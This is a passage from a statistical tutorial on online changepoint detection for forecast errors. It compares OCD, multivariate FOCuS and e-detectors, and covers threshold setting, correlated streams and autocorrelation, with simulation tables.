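| 4 | 5, 2, 1 | 1 | 5, 2, 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 4, 1, −1 | 2 | 9, 3, 0 | 16 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 5, 3, 1 | 3 | 14, 6, 1 | 25 | 12.3 |

The third error in A resets the recursion to zero, so OCD discards everything before the change. By the sixth observation, the tail covers exactly the three shifted errors. B contributes $6^2/3=12$ to the dense statistic and C contributes 0.3. With three streams, the sparse threshold $\sqrt{2\log p}$ is 1.5, so the sparse statistic keeps B, whose normalized sum is $6/\sqrt3=3.5$, and drops C, whose normalized sum is 0.6.

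### Computation and storage

OCD keeps a sum for every combination of anchor, stream and assumed shift, so the work per observation and the storage both grow with $p^2\log p$. For 100 streams, this is 16 tables of 10,000 sums. The tables stay the same size as errors arrive, so OCD is online in Chen and colleagues' strict sense.

In practice OCD needs much less than this. Two anchors with the same tail length have identical sums because both add up the same recent errors, so the R package *ocd* stores one set of sums per distinct tail length. Chen and colleagues report large savings but have no proof of how many distinct lengths to expect.

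### How the delay depends on the number of affected streams

The dense statistic is the sum of about $p$ squares. Without a change, its mean is about $p$ and its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2p}$. A change that occurred $m$ observations ago raises the mean by about $m\vartheta^2$. The change becomes detectable once this increase is several times $\sqrt{2p}$, so the delay is roughly proportional to $\sqrt p/\vartheta^2$, however many streams are affected.

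If $s$ streams share the change equally, each has a squared shift of $\vartheta^2/s$. The largest of $p$ squared noise terms is about $2\log p$, so an affected stream stands out after about $2s\log p/\vartheta^2$ observations. Searching for individual streams is therefore faster than using the dense statistic when $s$ is well below $\sqrt p$ (10 for 100 streams).

Chen and colleagues prove a bound of this form. If $\beta$ is close to the true size and the average run length is not extremely long, the average delay is at most a constant times

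$$\frac{\min(s,\sqrt p)\,\log^2(ep)}{\vartheta^2}.$$

Here $s$ is the effective sparsity, which ignores streams with negligible shifts, and $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm. The bound for the worst possible history before the change has $s$ in place of $\min(s,\sqrt p)$, so it keeps growing with the number of affected streams. Both results apply to a variant of OCD with tails between half and three quarters as long as those in the original, which makes it easier to prove that old errors drop out. The original usually reacts faster, up to twice as fast.

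The turning point near $\sqrt p$ is a property of the problem, so another algorithm would not remove it. *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (Moen, 2025) proves a lower limit on the delay of any detector that controls the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The paper's detector, CHAD, matches this limit up to a factor logarithmic in the time of the change, and its delay has the same two regimes.

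### The theoretical thresholds

Chen and colleagues also prove that certain thresholds guarantee an average run length of at least $\gamma$. Their diagonal statistic leaves out the factor of two, so the table doubles its threshold. The off-diagonal statistics are sums of squares, so their thresholds need no conversion. The table's numbers are for 100 streams and an average run length of 5,000.

| Statistic | Threshold | Value |
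|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | $2\log\{24p\gamma\log_2(4p)\}$ | 36.9 (18.5 undoubled) |
| Dense | $p-1+T+\sqrt{2(p-1)T}$, with $T=2\log\{24p\gamma\log_2(2p)\}$ | 221 |
| Sparse | $8\log\{24p\gamma\log_2(2p)\}$ | 147 |

The dense threshold looks high next to the 31 used for one stream, but the dense statistic averages 99 when nothing has changed.

These thresholds are conservative. The proof limits the probability of a false alarm within the first 5,000 observations to 25%, compared with the 63% that an average run length of 5,000 usually implies. If false alarms arrive at a steady rate, the average run length is at least about 17,000. The higher thresholds also delay detection. Chen and colleagues instead set the thresholds by simulation in their experiments.

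### Detection delays in simulations

The main experiment used 100 streams, an average run length of 5,000 and 200 repetitions for each setting. The change was present from the first observation, and its direction was random, so the affected streams had shifts of different sizes and signs. Chen and colleagues gave OCD the correct total size of the change as $\beta$. The table shows the average delay.

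| Total size of the change | 1 stream affected | 10 streams affected | 100 streams affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 14 | 20 |
| 1 | 39 | 50 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 197 | 279 |
| 0.25 | 434 | 648 | 1,065 |

Halving the total size of the change multiplies the delay by about three to four, close to the factor of four that theory predicts. At a total size of 1, detection takes about twice as long when the change is spread over 100 streams as when it is in one. With daily forecasts, detecting the spread-out change takes 73 days, with shifts that average about a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with 3,100 days for one office alone.

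Each of the three statistics was usually the first to react to the kind of change it was designed for. For changes with a total size of 1, the diagonal statistic reacted first in about 80% of runs with one affected stream, the sparse statistic in 74% of runs with 10, and the dense statistic in 85% of runs with 100. Using only the wrong statistic slows detection. When all 100 streams were affected, the diagonal statistic took 170 observations to detect the change, compared with 75 for the dense statistic.

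### Misstating the smallest change

Forecasters rarely know how large a change to expect, so Chen and colleagues also ran OCD with $\beta$ four times too large and four times too small. The table shows the delays for a change of total size 1.

| Affected streams | $\beta$ four times too large | $\beta$ correct | $\beta$ four times too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 39 | 45 |
| 10 | 47 | 50 | 55 |
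| 100 | 71 | 73 | 74 |

The delays barely depend on $\beta$ when many streams change, because the off-diagonal statistics use the assumed shifts only to choose a tail length. When only one stream changes, an overstated $\beta$ works better than the correct one because the grid then includes larger shifts. With $\beta=1$ and 100 streams, the largest assumed shift is 0.36, although a stream that carries the whole change shifts by 1. Page's recursion then gains $0.36\times(2-0.36)=0.59$ per observation instead of 1. With $\beta=4$, the grid includes a shift of 1.02, which is close to the true value. A forecaster mainly concerned about a change at a single office should therefore set $\beta$ to two or three times the smallest change of interest.

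### Comparison with other multistream detectors

Chen and colleagues compared OCD with three older methods. Mei's (2010) method runs Page's recursion in every stream for one assumed shift and uses the sum and the maximum of the results. Xie and Siegmund (2013) and Chan (2017) proposed similar methods that use moving windows of up to 200 observations and assume that only a certain fraction of the streams changes. All the methods had an average run length of about 5,000.

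| Streams | Affected | Total size | OCD | Mei | Xie–Siegmund | Chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 47 | 126 | 47 | 42 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.25 | 584 | 970 | 2,147 | 1,889 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 74 | 268 | 90 | 102 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.25 | 1,006 | 1,913 | 3,598 | 3,407 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 1 | 67 | 317 | 80 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 361 | 2,127 | 1,020 | 2,075 |

Chan's method detected the change 10% to 12% faster than OCD when five streams changed by a total of 1. With 100 streams and a total change of 0.25, OCD took less than a third as long as either window method to detect it. A full window of 200 observations provides only $200\times0.25^2=12.5$ units of evidence about such a change, less than one standard deviation of the noise in a sum over 100 streams. A wider window would help but would require more computation.

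Chen and colleagues found no public code for the older methods, so they wrote their own versions and adapted them to changes of unknown size and sign. Moen later ran a separate comparison on 100 streams of 2,000 observations, with a change after observation 667 and thresholds set for a 5% probability of a false alarm. OCD, CHAD, multivariate FOCuS and the two window methods performed almost the same, and only Mei's method was much slower to detect large changes. OCD was slightly slower than CHAD and multivariate FOCuS when only one stream changed. A stricter threshold may explain part of this delay relative to CHAD, since OCD's false alarm rate was 3.9% and CHAD's was 5.7%. The series ended 1,333 observations after the change, too soon to show the very long delays of the window methods.

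### Detecting an earthquake

Chen and colleagues also tested OCD on 740 seconds of ground motion from 13 stations near Parkfield, California. Each station measures three directions, which gives 39 streams. They filtered the recordings, reduced them to 16 values a second, fitted an autoregressive model and kept its residuals, so the preparation resembled the monitoring of forecast errors. They estimated each stream's baseline mean and variance from the first four minutes.

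An earthquake of magnitude 1.47 struck about 50 km away at 02:09:54.0, and the dense statistic raised an alarm at 02:10:03.8. The fastest seismic waves travel at up to 6 km a second, so they took at least 8.3 seconds to arrive. OCD reacted at most 1.5 seconds, or about 24 observations, after the waves reached the area. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 150, and the threshold allowed about one false alarm a day. Unlike in the Royal Mail series, the date of the change is known independently, but the change was much larger than a typical forecast bias.

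### Multivariate FOCuS

OCD avoids searching over start times by letting anchors choose them. Pishchagina, Romano and colleagues (2023), in *Online Multivariate Changepoint Detection*, extended FOCuS to several streams so that it makes the full search. Their algorithm, MdFOCuS, calculates the exact GLR statistic. With a baseline of zero this is

$$\max_{0\le s<n}\;\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{(S_n^j-S_s^j)^2}{n-s},$$

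where $S_n^j$ is the sum of the first $n$ errors in stream $j$. Like FOCuS, MdFOCuS also has a version for an unknown baseline.

MdFOCuS extends the single-stream geometry to $p$ streams. Each possible start time becomes a point whose coordinates are the time and the $p$ cumulative sums, so two streams give a path in three-dimensional space. MdFOCuS keeps only the start times whose points are on the convex hull. Rebuilding the hull at every observation would be slow, so the program waits until the list of candidates is about twice as long as it was after the last rebuild.

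More points lie on the hull as the number of dimensions rises. For independent errors, the expected number grows with $(\log n)^p$. After 10,000 observations, Pishchagina and colleagues' exact formula gives about 20 candidates for one stream, 96 for two, 317 for three and 1,600 for five. With five streams, MdFOCuS would keep about one start time in six, and with more than five it is impractical.

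For more streams, Pishchagina and colleagues find the hull for each of several small groups of streams, usually pairs, and pool the surviving start times. They then calculate the statistic over all the streams at these times only. The result can be slightly below the exact maximum but never above it. With pairs, an R version processed 10,000 observations of 100 streams in about 100 seconds, about as long as OCD took.

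MdFOCuS can also detect sparse changes. At each candidate start time, it sorts the streams by their contribution and sums the largest one, two, four and so on, with a separate threshold for each number. The best start time for any of these sums is also on the hull, so the candidate list stays the same. This refinement helps little with only a few streams, because the dense threshold is hardly higher than the sparse ones when the logarithm of the average run length is much larger than $p$.

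### Multivariate FOCuS and OCD on the same data

Pishchagina and colleagues compared the two methods on 3, 5 and 100 streams, with thresholds set for an average run length of 5,000 and a change after 1,000 observations. They describe the size of a change as the sum of the squared shifts. Their delays match those of Chen and colleagues only if the size is the square root of that sum, the total size $\vartheta$, so the table uses the square root. It shows average delays over 300 simulations with 100 streams.

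| Total size | Affected | MdFOCuS, baseline known | OCD, baseline known | MdFOCuS, baseline unknown | OCD, baseline from 250 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 108 | 105 | 122 | 860 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 255 | 244 | 366 | 2,841 |
| 1 | 1 | 28 | 39 | 28 | 317 |
| 1 | 10 | 47 | 51 | 49 | 600 |
| 1 | 100 | 69 | 68 | 76 | 1,466 |

When the baseline is known, OCD and MdFOCuS perform similarly. OCD is slightly faster for small changes, and MdFOCuS is clearly faster when a large change affects one stream. With three streams, OCD was also slower for very small changes, taking 1,228 observations to detect a change of total size 0.125 in one stream, against 807 for MdFOCuS. Pishchagina and colleagues attribute this to OCD losing power when the true shift lies outside its grid.

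The last column shows the risk of monitoring many forecasts with an estimated baseline. With 250 training errors, the estimated mean of each stream is typically wrong by $1/\sqrt{250}=0.06$ standard deviations, which is harmless in one stream. Over 100 streams, these mistakes combine into a permanent false change of total size $\sqrt{100/250}=0.63$. To keep the false alarm rate down, the threshold must be high enough that this false change doesn't trigger an alarm, but then OCD also misses real changes. Doubling the training period to 500 errors cut the delay for 100 affected streams from 1,466 to 824, still 12 times as long as with a known baseline.

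In general, the false change has a total size of about $\sqrt{p/M}$ for $M$ training errors. To keep it below 0.1 with 100 streams, a forecaster needs 10,000 training errors, or 27 years of daily data. Royal Mail's 123 training days would be enough to treat the baseline as known for one office but not for 100. The comparison in the table slightly favors MdFOCuS, because it could learn the baseline from all 1,000 observations before the change and OCD had only 250. Even so, the version of MdFOCuS for an unknown baseline is the better choice for most collections of forecasts.

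A simpler option is to run ordinary FOCuS in each stream and monitor both the largest statistic and the sum. With a known baseline and a total change size of 1, this method detected a change in one stream after 27 observations, marginally faster than MdFOCuS, but needed 117 when all 100 streams changed. FOCuS searches for the best start time separately in each stream, so the sum accumulates noise from all 100 searches.

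The *focus* package from Romano and colleagues uses the full hull for up to five streams. With more streams, the user has to list the groups. Each stream can have its own distribution, so an office could combine normally distributed errors with daily counts of late deliveries. The package lacks the sparse version, which is in the code Pishchagina and colleagues published with their paper.

### When the streams are correlated

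Both methods assume that the errors in different streams are independent. Errors from delivery offices would rarely be independent, since a snowstorm or a national sale makes many forecasts wrong on the same day. Suppose that the errors of any two of 100 offices have a correlation of 0.5. A shared shock then moves all the sums together, and for a given start time the dense statistic has about a 6% probability of exceeding 221 without any change. For independent errors, the probability is less than one in 90 million.

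Raising the threshold restores the false alarm rate but makes the detector more likely to miss changes that affect few streams. Tveten, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020) illustrate this in *Scalable changepoint and anomaly detection in cross-correlated data* with 1,000 simulated observations of ten streams with a pairwise correlation of 0.5. Three temporary shifts affected two, ten and one of the streams. With the false alarm probability set to 5% for both versions of their offline detector, the version that modelled the correlation found all three shifts, while the version that ignored it found only the one that affected all ten streams.

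A shift in one stream is easier to detect if the detector accounts for the streams correlated with it, because they predict part of its noise. In the example with 100 offices, the other offices explain almost half the variance of each office's errors. A shift in one office then gives nearly twice as much evidence per day as it would if the offices were independent. Shifts that all the offices share are much harder to detect, because they look like another shared shock. If every office shifts upward by a tenth of a standard deviation, the evidence per day is 0.02, compared with 1 if the offices were independent, and monitoring the total does no better.

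Chen and colleagues suggest removing the correlation between streams before running OCD, a step known as pre-whitening. The forecaster estimates the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the training errors and multiplies each day's vector of errors by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which gives uncorrelated streams with variance one. This mixes the streams, so a change in one office could spread to many of them. The spread is small here with the symmetric square root, which turns a shift of 1 in one office into a shift of 1.40 in its own new stream and −0.01 in each of the others. Other square roots, such as the one from a Cholesky decomposition, can spread the change much more widely.

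Estimating $\Sigma$ is the difficult part. For 100 streams it has 5,050 distinct entries, and with fewer training days than streams the estimate has no inverse. The remedy is to assume some structure. Tveten and colleagues estimate the inverse of $\Sigma$ directly, assuming that each stream depends, given all the others, only on its neighbours in some ordering. Their method beat detectors that ignored correlation even when this assumption was wrong. For another offline method, *High-dimensional changepoint estimation via sparse projection* (2016) shows that dependence between streams does not slow the rate at which the estimates improve, provided the dependence is not too strong and its structure is estimated reasonably well.

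When most of the correlation comes from shocks that affect all the offices alike, a simpler correction works almost as well as pre-whitening. The forecaster subtracts the day's average error over all offices from each office's error, then divides the result by its standard deviation in the training period. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, a shift of 1 in one office becomes 1.41, practically the same as after pre-whitening. OCD or MdFOCuS can monitor these scaled differences for local changes. The daily average needs its own FOCuS detector because subtracting it removes any shift that all the offices share.

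Neither alarm identifies which offices' errors have changed. *Inference in high-dimensional online changepoint detection* (2021) shows how to estimate the affected streams after an alarm and how to construct a confidence interval for the time of the change.

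## Setting thresholds and false alarm rates

A lower threshold shortens the delay in detecting every change, so the only reason to raise it is to reduce false alarms. The forecaster has to decide what false alarm rate is acceptable and how to measure that rate. Most of the examples so far used a threshold of 31, which is stricter than daily forecasts usually need.

### Three guarantees

A forecaster can ask for a minimum average run length or for a limit on the probability of a false alarm, either over a fixed horizon or over all time. Yu and colleagues prove sufficient thresholds for all three guarantees when the baseline mean is unknown. The table assumes standard normal errors and squares their thresholds because their statistic is the square root of the GLR statistic.

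| Guarantee | Threshold | Value for daily errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average run length of at least $\gamma$ | $6\log(\gamma+1)+2\log 2$, constant | 50.6 for ten years |
| Probability of at most $\alpha$ in any stretch of $h$ errors | $2\log(2h^2/\alpha)$, constant | 31.0 for 5% and one year |
| Probability of at most $\alpha$ of ever raising a false alarm | $8\log(n/\alpha)$, rising with the number of errors $n$ | for 5%, 71.2 after one year and 89.6 after ten |

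The second threshold has the simplest derivation. If there is no change, the statistic comparing the errors before and after one possible changepoint exceeds a threshold $c$ with probability at most $2e^{-c/2}$. A detector that looks back over the last $h$ errors makes at most $h^2$ such comparisons in $h$ steps, so the probability that any of them exceeds $c$ is at most $2h^2e^{-c/2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $c$ gives the formula.

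This argument adds up the probabilities as if every comparison were a separate chance of a false alarm. Neighbouring comparisons share nearly all their errors, so the true probability is much lower and the threshold is higher than it needs to be. The other two thresholds are even further above what is needed. A 5% probability per year corresponds to an average run length of about 19 years, so a ten-year run length should need a lower threshold, but the proven one is 50.6. Yu and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, and they recommend setting thresholds by simulation in practice.

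The last threshold in the table has to rise over time because noise in the errors eventually pushes the statistic past any fixed level. A later change therefore takes longer to detect, and the extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

With a constant threshold $c$, the false alarm rate falls roughly in proportion to $e^{-c/2}$, so making false alarms ten times rarer requires raising the threshold by $2\log 10 \approx 4.6$. Lorden's *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971) shows the corresponding effect on delay, which grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms.

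### Finding the threshold by simulation

For the first two guarantees, the forecaster can get a direct estimate by simulation instead of relying on the loose proofs. To limit the false alarm probability over a fixed horizon, the forecaster follows four steps.

1. Generate a change-free series of errors as long as the horizon, either from a normal distribution or by resampling past errors from a stretch in which PELT found no change.
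2. Run the detector over the whole series without a threshold, and record the largest value of the statistic.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. For a false alarm probability of 1%, use the 99th percentile of the recorded maxima.

Romano and colleagues simulate 500 series of 100,000 independent normal values and use the *focus* package to run a detector for upward shifts with an unknown baseline. The 99th percentile of the 500 maximum statistics is 31.2. A union bound over all the comparisons gives a threshold of about 55 for the same detector and horizon, so using the simulated threshold cuts the detection delay by more than 40%.

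The 99th percentile of 500 maxima depends on only the largest five or six, so the threshold would move if another 500 series gave slightly different values. The true false alarm probability at the estimated threshold could plausibly be between 0.4% and 2.3%, which corresponds to about 1.7 units of threshold in either direction. A forecaster with daily data can do many more runs because each series is much shorter.

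The simulation should copy every step of the real procedure. If the forecaster will estimate the baseline from 123 training errors, each simulated run should draw 123 errors, estimate the mean and variance from them, and only then start monitoring. Otherwise the threshold will not account for the extra false alarms that a poorly estimated baseline causes. The simulated horizon should also match the real one. For the basketball example, Romano and colleagues describe resampling 640 games per run, but their code draws 1,000, which raises the threshold by a little under one unit according to the logarithmic rule.

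Resampling is useful when errors are not normally distributed, because the simulated series keep the outliers found in the real errors. However, drawing errors one at a time destroys any autocorrelation, so the threshold can be far too low when errors are dependent. The resampled errors, like those being monitored, should come from real forecasts and not from the model's fit to its training data.

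Foo and Chang (2026) followed this principle in *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks*, where they monitored the internal state of a rainfall forecasting network for signs of drought. They trained the network on the earliest data, set the CUSUM threshold on a later period and evaluated the alarms on the final period. The calibration period excluded years with declared droughts, and they resampled it to get an average run length of one year.

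### Thresholds for an average run length

Simulating an average run length directly is slow because each run must continue until it raises a false alarm. If waiting times are exponentially distributed, about 5% of runs last more than three times the average. Chen and colleagues shorten the simulations for OCD by stopping every run at the target run length $\gamma$.

The shortcut treats the waiting time until a false alarm as exponentially distributed. If the mean wait is $\gamma$ observations, the probability of no false alarm in the first $\gamma$ is $1/e$, or about 37%. Chen and colleagues simulate many series of length $\gamma$ with no change, record the maximum of the statistic in each, and choose the threshold that 37% of these maxima fall below.

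OCD raises an alarm when any of its three statistics (diagonal, dense or sparse) crosses its threshold. Chen and colleagues first find a separate threshold for each statistic. Used together, these thresholds would give up to three times as many false alarms as intended, so a second set of simulations adjusts them. For each new simulated record, the program divides every statistic by its own threshold and keeps the largest ratio. It then multiplies all three thresholds by the value that 37% of these ratios fall below.

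Chen and colleagues checked the result with a target of 5,000, stopping each of 500 runs after at most 20,000 observations. If the waiting times are exponential, the runs that raise an alarm by then should take 4,627 observations on average. The simulated averages ranged from 4,384 to 5,292 across four settings with 100 or 1,000 streams.

### Converting between guarantees

The same approximation converts one guarantee into another. The probability of a false alarm within $h$ observations is about

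$$1-e^{-h/\gamma}.$$

A false alarm probability of 1% over 100,000 observations corresponds to an average run length of about 10 million observations, and 5% over a 90-day season corresponds to about 1,750 days.

The threshold of 31 is strict. By the same conversion, the one-sided detector in the *focus* example gives one false alarm in about 10 million observations. A two-sided detector would give one in about 5 million, or 13,700 years of daily forecasts. An office that accepts one false alarm in ten years can lower the threshold by $2\log(5{,}000{,}000/3{,}650)=14.4$, to about 17. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 17 days instead of 31, and a shift of half that size takes 67 days instead of 124. This estimate assumes independent normal errors. At a threshold of 17, a single error of 4.1 standard deviations raises an alarm, and such errors are much more common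 in real forecasts than under the normal distribution.

The conversion can be wrong for two reasons. A baseline estimated on a short training period has a permanent bias, which makes false alarms more likely as monitoring continues. The detector's false alarms may also come early. For example, a detector that raises an alarm on the first day with probability 50%, and otherwise waits 2,000 days, has an average run length of about 1,000 days but would be useless to a forecaster.

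### Many series at once

False alarms add up across series. Suppose an organisation monitors 100 hourly series, each with a detector whose average run length is 10,000 hours, and restarts a detector after every alarm. The series produce 876,000 observations a year, so the organisation should expect about 88 false alarms a year, or one every four days. Running one detector on the signed errors and another on the squared errors doubles this number.

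Correlation between the series changes the timing of false alarms but not their expected number. A shared shock can set off many detectors on the same day, and long quiet periods then follow.

To average one false alarm a year across all 100 series, each series needs an average run length of 876,000 hours, or 100 years. This raises the threshold by only $2\log 87.6=8.9$. Detection takes about 9 hours longer for a shift of one standard deviation and about 36 hours longer for a shift of half a standard deviation. A forecaster with many series should usually accept this delay, because staff who investigate two false alarms a week will soon start to ignore the real ones.

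### The cost of a short history

When the detector estimates the baseline from the same stream, a higher threshold also requires more history before a shift. If $n_0$ errors precede a shift of $d$ standard deviations, the evidence for the shift averages at most $n_0d^2$. With 100 errors before a shift of half a standard deviation, this limit is 25, below a threshold of 31.

An alarm can still occur by chance. As monitoring continues, the average after the change becomes almost exact, but the average of the first 100 errors still has a standard error of 0.1. In the long run, the statistic passes 31 only if that early average is at least 0.057 standard deviations from the true baseline, in the direction away from the shift. The probability of this is about 28%, and searching over neighbouring start times raises it a little. Waiting longer does not raise it, because the first 100 errors do not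 change.

The same limit gives a rule for how much history is enough. With a known baseline, the delay would be $c/d^2$ at threshold $c$. If the history is $r$ times as long as this delay, the actual delay is $c/d^2$ multiplied by $r/(r-1)$. The delay doubles when $r = 2$ and is 11% longer when $r = 10$.

A lower threshold reduces both the detection delay and the number of errors needed before the change. At a threshold of 17, with 100 errors before the change, a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 210 observations to detect. With 680 errors before the change, it takes about 75.

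### An underestimated variance

A threshold gives the intended false alarm rate only if the errors are standardised with the correct variance. If the assumed standard deviation is 10% too small, every statistic is about 23% too large, and a threshold of 31 works like one of 25. Because the false alarm rate depends exponentially on the threshold, false alarms become much more frequent. The table shows roughly how many times more often they occur.

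| Assumed standard deviation | Threshold of 17 | Threshold of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% too small | 2 times | 5 times |
| 10% too small | 5 times | 20 times |
| 20% too small | 20 times | 250 times |

A standard deviation estimated from $M$ independent normal errors has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{2M}$, which is 6.4% for the 123 days from July to October. At a threshold of 31, a typical underestimate from that many days makes false alarms about seven times as frequent. Keeping the typical increase below a factor of two takes about 1,000 training errors.

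Overestimating the standard deviation does less harm than underestimating it. If the assumed value is 10% too large, detection takes 21% longer but false alarms become much rarer. Rounding the estimate up is therefore sensible when the training period is short.

Romano and colleagues used the joint detector for mean and variance on the basketball margins because a small change in the assumed variance shifts the threshold of a mean-only detector enough to delay detection or cause false alarms.

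### Boundaries for unlimited monitoring

No simulation can cover an unlimited horizon, so a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm has to come from theory. In 1996, Chia-Shang Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proposed treating monitoring as one long statistical test. The forecaster has $M$ training errors that contain no change and wants the probability of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period to be at most $\alpha$. Grundy and colleagues' detector, with its training period and rising boundary, follows this approach.

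Later work simplified the boundary. Let $Q_k$ be the sum of the first $k$ monitored errors, after subtracting the training average from each. Ghezzi, Rossi and Trapani (2024), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection*, describe the standard rule, which raises an alarm when

$$|Q_k|\ge c\,\sigma\sqrt M\left(1+\frac kM\right)\left(\frac{k}{M+k}\right)^{\eta}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors, or its long-run version if they are autocorrelated, and $c$ is a critical value that depends on $\alpha$ and $\eta$. The user chooses $\eta$ between 0 and ½. When $\eta = ½$, the boundary is $c$ times the standard deviation of $Q_k$, including the uncertainty in the training average. When $\eta = 0$, the boundary starts much higher than this, which makes early false alarms unlikely but slows the detection of early changes.

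For $\eta=0$ and unlimited monitoring, the critical value for a 5% false alarm probability is about 2.24. With 123 training errors, the boundary starts at about 25 and rises by 0.2 with every observation. A shift of one standard deviation then takes about 31 observations to detect if it occurs at the start of monitoring, 56 if it occurs after 100 observations and 124 if it occurs after a year. Later shifts take longer to detect because the sum always starts at the beginning of monitoring and the boundary keeps rising. Grundy and colleagues reduce this delay by comparing $Q_k$ with its earlier values.

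A larger $\eta$ speeds up detection of early changes. Ghezzi and colleagues use values above ½, which make the boundary so low at first that noise alone would cross it, so their detector skips a short stretch after the training period. They find that no single value gives the fastest detection for every time of change, so they also monitor with several values at once and raise an alarm when the detector crosses any of the boundaries. They set the critical values to keep the overall false alarm probability at $\alpha$.

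These guarantees are approximate and become more accurate as the training period grows, so a forecaster with a short training period should test them by simulation over a long finite horizon. Ghezzi and colleagues fix the horizon in advance, and *Multi-purpose open-end monitoring procedures for multivariate observations* (2022) reports that most methods of this kind do the same.

### E-detectors

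Simulation needs a good model of the errors or a long change-free record. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed a method that needs neither. An e-detector is a statistic $M_n$ that is never negative and, when nothing has changed, satisfies

$$E[M_\tau]\le E[\tau]$$

for every rule $\tau$ for when to stop monitoring. If the rule is to stop when $M_n$ first reaches 1,000, the left side is at least 1,000, so the average run length must be too. The threshold is simply the target run length.

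For normal errors and an assumed shift $d$, one e-detector is

$$M_n=L_n(M_{n-1}+1),\qquad L_n=e^{de_n-d^2/2},\qquad M_0=0.$$

When there is no change, the factor $L_n$ averages one, so the recursion behaves like the fortune of a gambler who adds one pound every day and stakes everything on a fair bet. Reaching 1,000 pounds then takes at least 1,000 days on average. If the errors shift by about $d$, the bets become favourable and the fortune grows exponentially.

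With $d=1$, the six errors 0, 1, 0, 5, 4 and 5 give values of 0.6, 2.6, 2.2, 289, 9,611 and about 865,000, so a threshold of 1,000 raises the alarm at the fifth error. Replacing $M_{n-1}+1$ with the larger of $M_{n-1}$ and 1 gives Page's recursion on a different scale. The values from this second version are never larger than those from the first, so at the same threshold it never raises an alarm sooner. Shin and colleagues recommend the first version when there is no way to calibrate a lower threshold for the second.

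The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so a forecaster can combine detectors for different shift sizes and both directions. The average of ten reaches the threshold whenever any one of them reaches ten times the threshold, so averaging raises the threshold for a single detector by at most $2\log 10=4.6$ on the doubled log scale.

The method also works when the errors are not normally or even identically distributed. Shin and colleagues applied it to the Cavaliers' winning margins, assuming only that no margin exceeds 80 points and that the average was at most −1 before the change. They looked for an average above 1, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games. The detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, as did the FOCuS detector with its resampled threshold. A delivery office could accept a bias of up to 50 parcels, and would then not need to estimate the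 baseline exactly.

E-detectors also limit early false alarms. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that the probability of a false alarm within $t$ observations is at most $t$ divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 1,000, that probability is at most 9% over 90 daily observations. This bound does not rely on the exponential approximation.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) constructs e-detectors for an unknown baseline. For a broad class of errors with light tails, the delay at a late change is about $2\log A/d^2$ for an average run length of $A$, which matches the usual rule for normal errors. If the forecaster knows the error distribution and it makes the change easier to detect than this class assumes, a detector designed for that distribution can be substantially faster.

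Saha and Ramdas also adapt the method to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. They weight each possible start time $s$ in proportion to $1/\{s(1+\log s)^2\}$, so that the weights add up to at most one, and use a threshold of $1/\alpha$. For a 5% limit this threshold is only 6.0 on the doubled scale, but the small weight of a start time after 1,000 errors adds about 23. The total is 29, compared with 13.8 for an average run length of 1,000, so a shift of one standard deviation takes roughly twice as long to detect.

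## Correcting for autocorrelated and heavy-tailed errors

Most thresholds in the previous section assume independent, normally distributed errors. Real forecast errors often depend on one another, and extreme values are more common than the normal distribution predicts. Both problems usually cause extra false alarms. The forecaster can check the training errors for them before monitoring begins. The table assumes daily data.

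| Problem | How it shows in the errors |
|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | With 123 errors, the correlation between successive errors lies outside ±0.18 |
| Heavy tails | Two or more errors beyond four standard deviations in five years, when normal errors give 0.1 on average |
| Volatility clustering | Successive squared errors are correlated although the errors are not |
| Leftover seasonality | Errors seven days apart are correlated, or the weekday averages differ |
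| Slow drift | A 30-day moving average wanders, and the autocorrelation fades very slowly |
| Retraining | The mean or variance jumps on the days when someone retrained the model |

Even when errors are independent, about one in twenty sample autocorrelations falls outside the ±0.18 band, so analysts often use the Ljung–Box test, which tests several lags together. An undetected shift can also look like autocorrelation. If the mean of independent errors rises by one standard deviation halfway through the training period, successive errors have a correlation of about 0.2. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) therefore suggests estimating the autocorrelation from a long stretch without changes.

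### Where autocorrelation comes from

Autocorrelated one-step errors mean the forecasts leave out something predictable. If the autocorrelation is 0.5, adding half of yesterday's error to today's forecast cuts the error variance by a quarter. If the forecaster can change the model, improving it this way is better than adjusting the detector.

Forecasts several steps ahead have autocorrelated errors even when the model is perfect. If an office forecasts seven days ahead, the errors for Friday and Saturday share six days of unforeseen events. For a random walk, a series that moves by an independent random amount each day, errors on consecutive days have a correlation of 6/7, and the correlation falls linearly to zero at a lag of seven days. The simplest remedy is to monitor the one-step errors of the same model, if it produces them.

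### Long-run variance

The long-run variance is the variance of the sum of many errors, divided by their number. It equals the ordinary variance plus twice the sum of the autocovariances at all positive lags. For an AR(1) process, whose autocorrelation at lag $k$ is $\phi^k$, it is $(1+\phi)/(1-\phi)$ times the ordinary variance. When $\phi=0.5$ this ratio is 3, so a threshold of 31 gives about as many false alarms as a threshold of 10 would with independent errors. They come every few hundred observations instead of every few million. For seven-day forecasts of a random walk, the ratio is 7.

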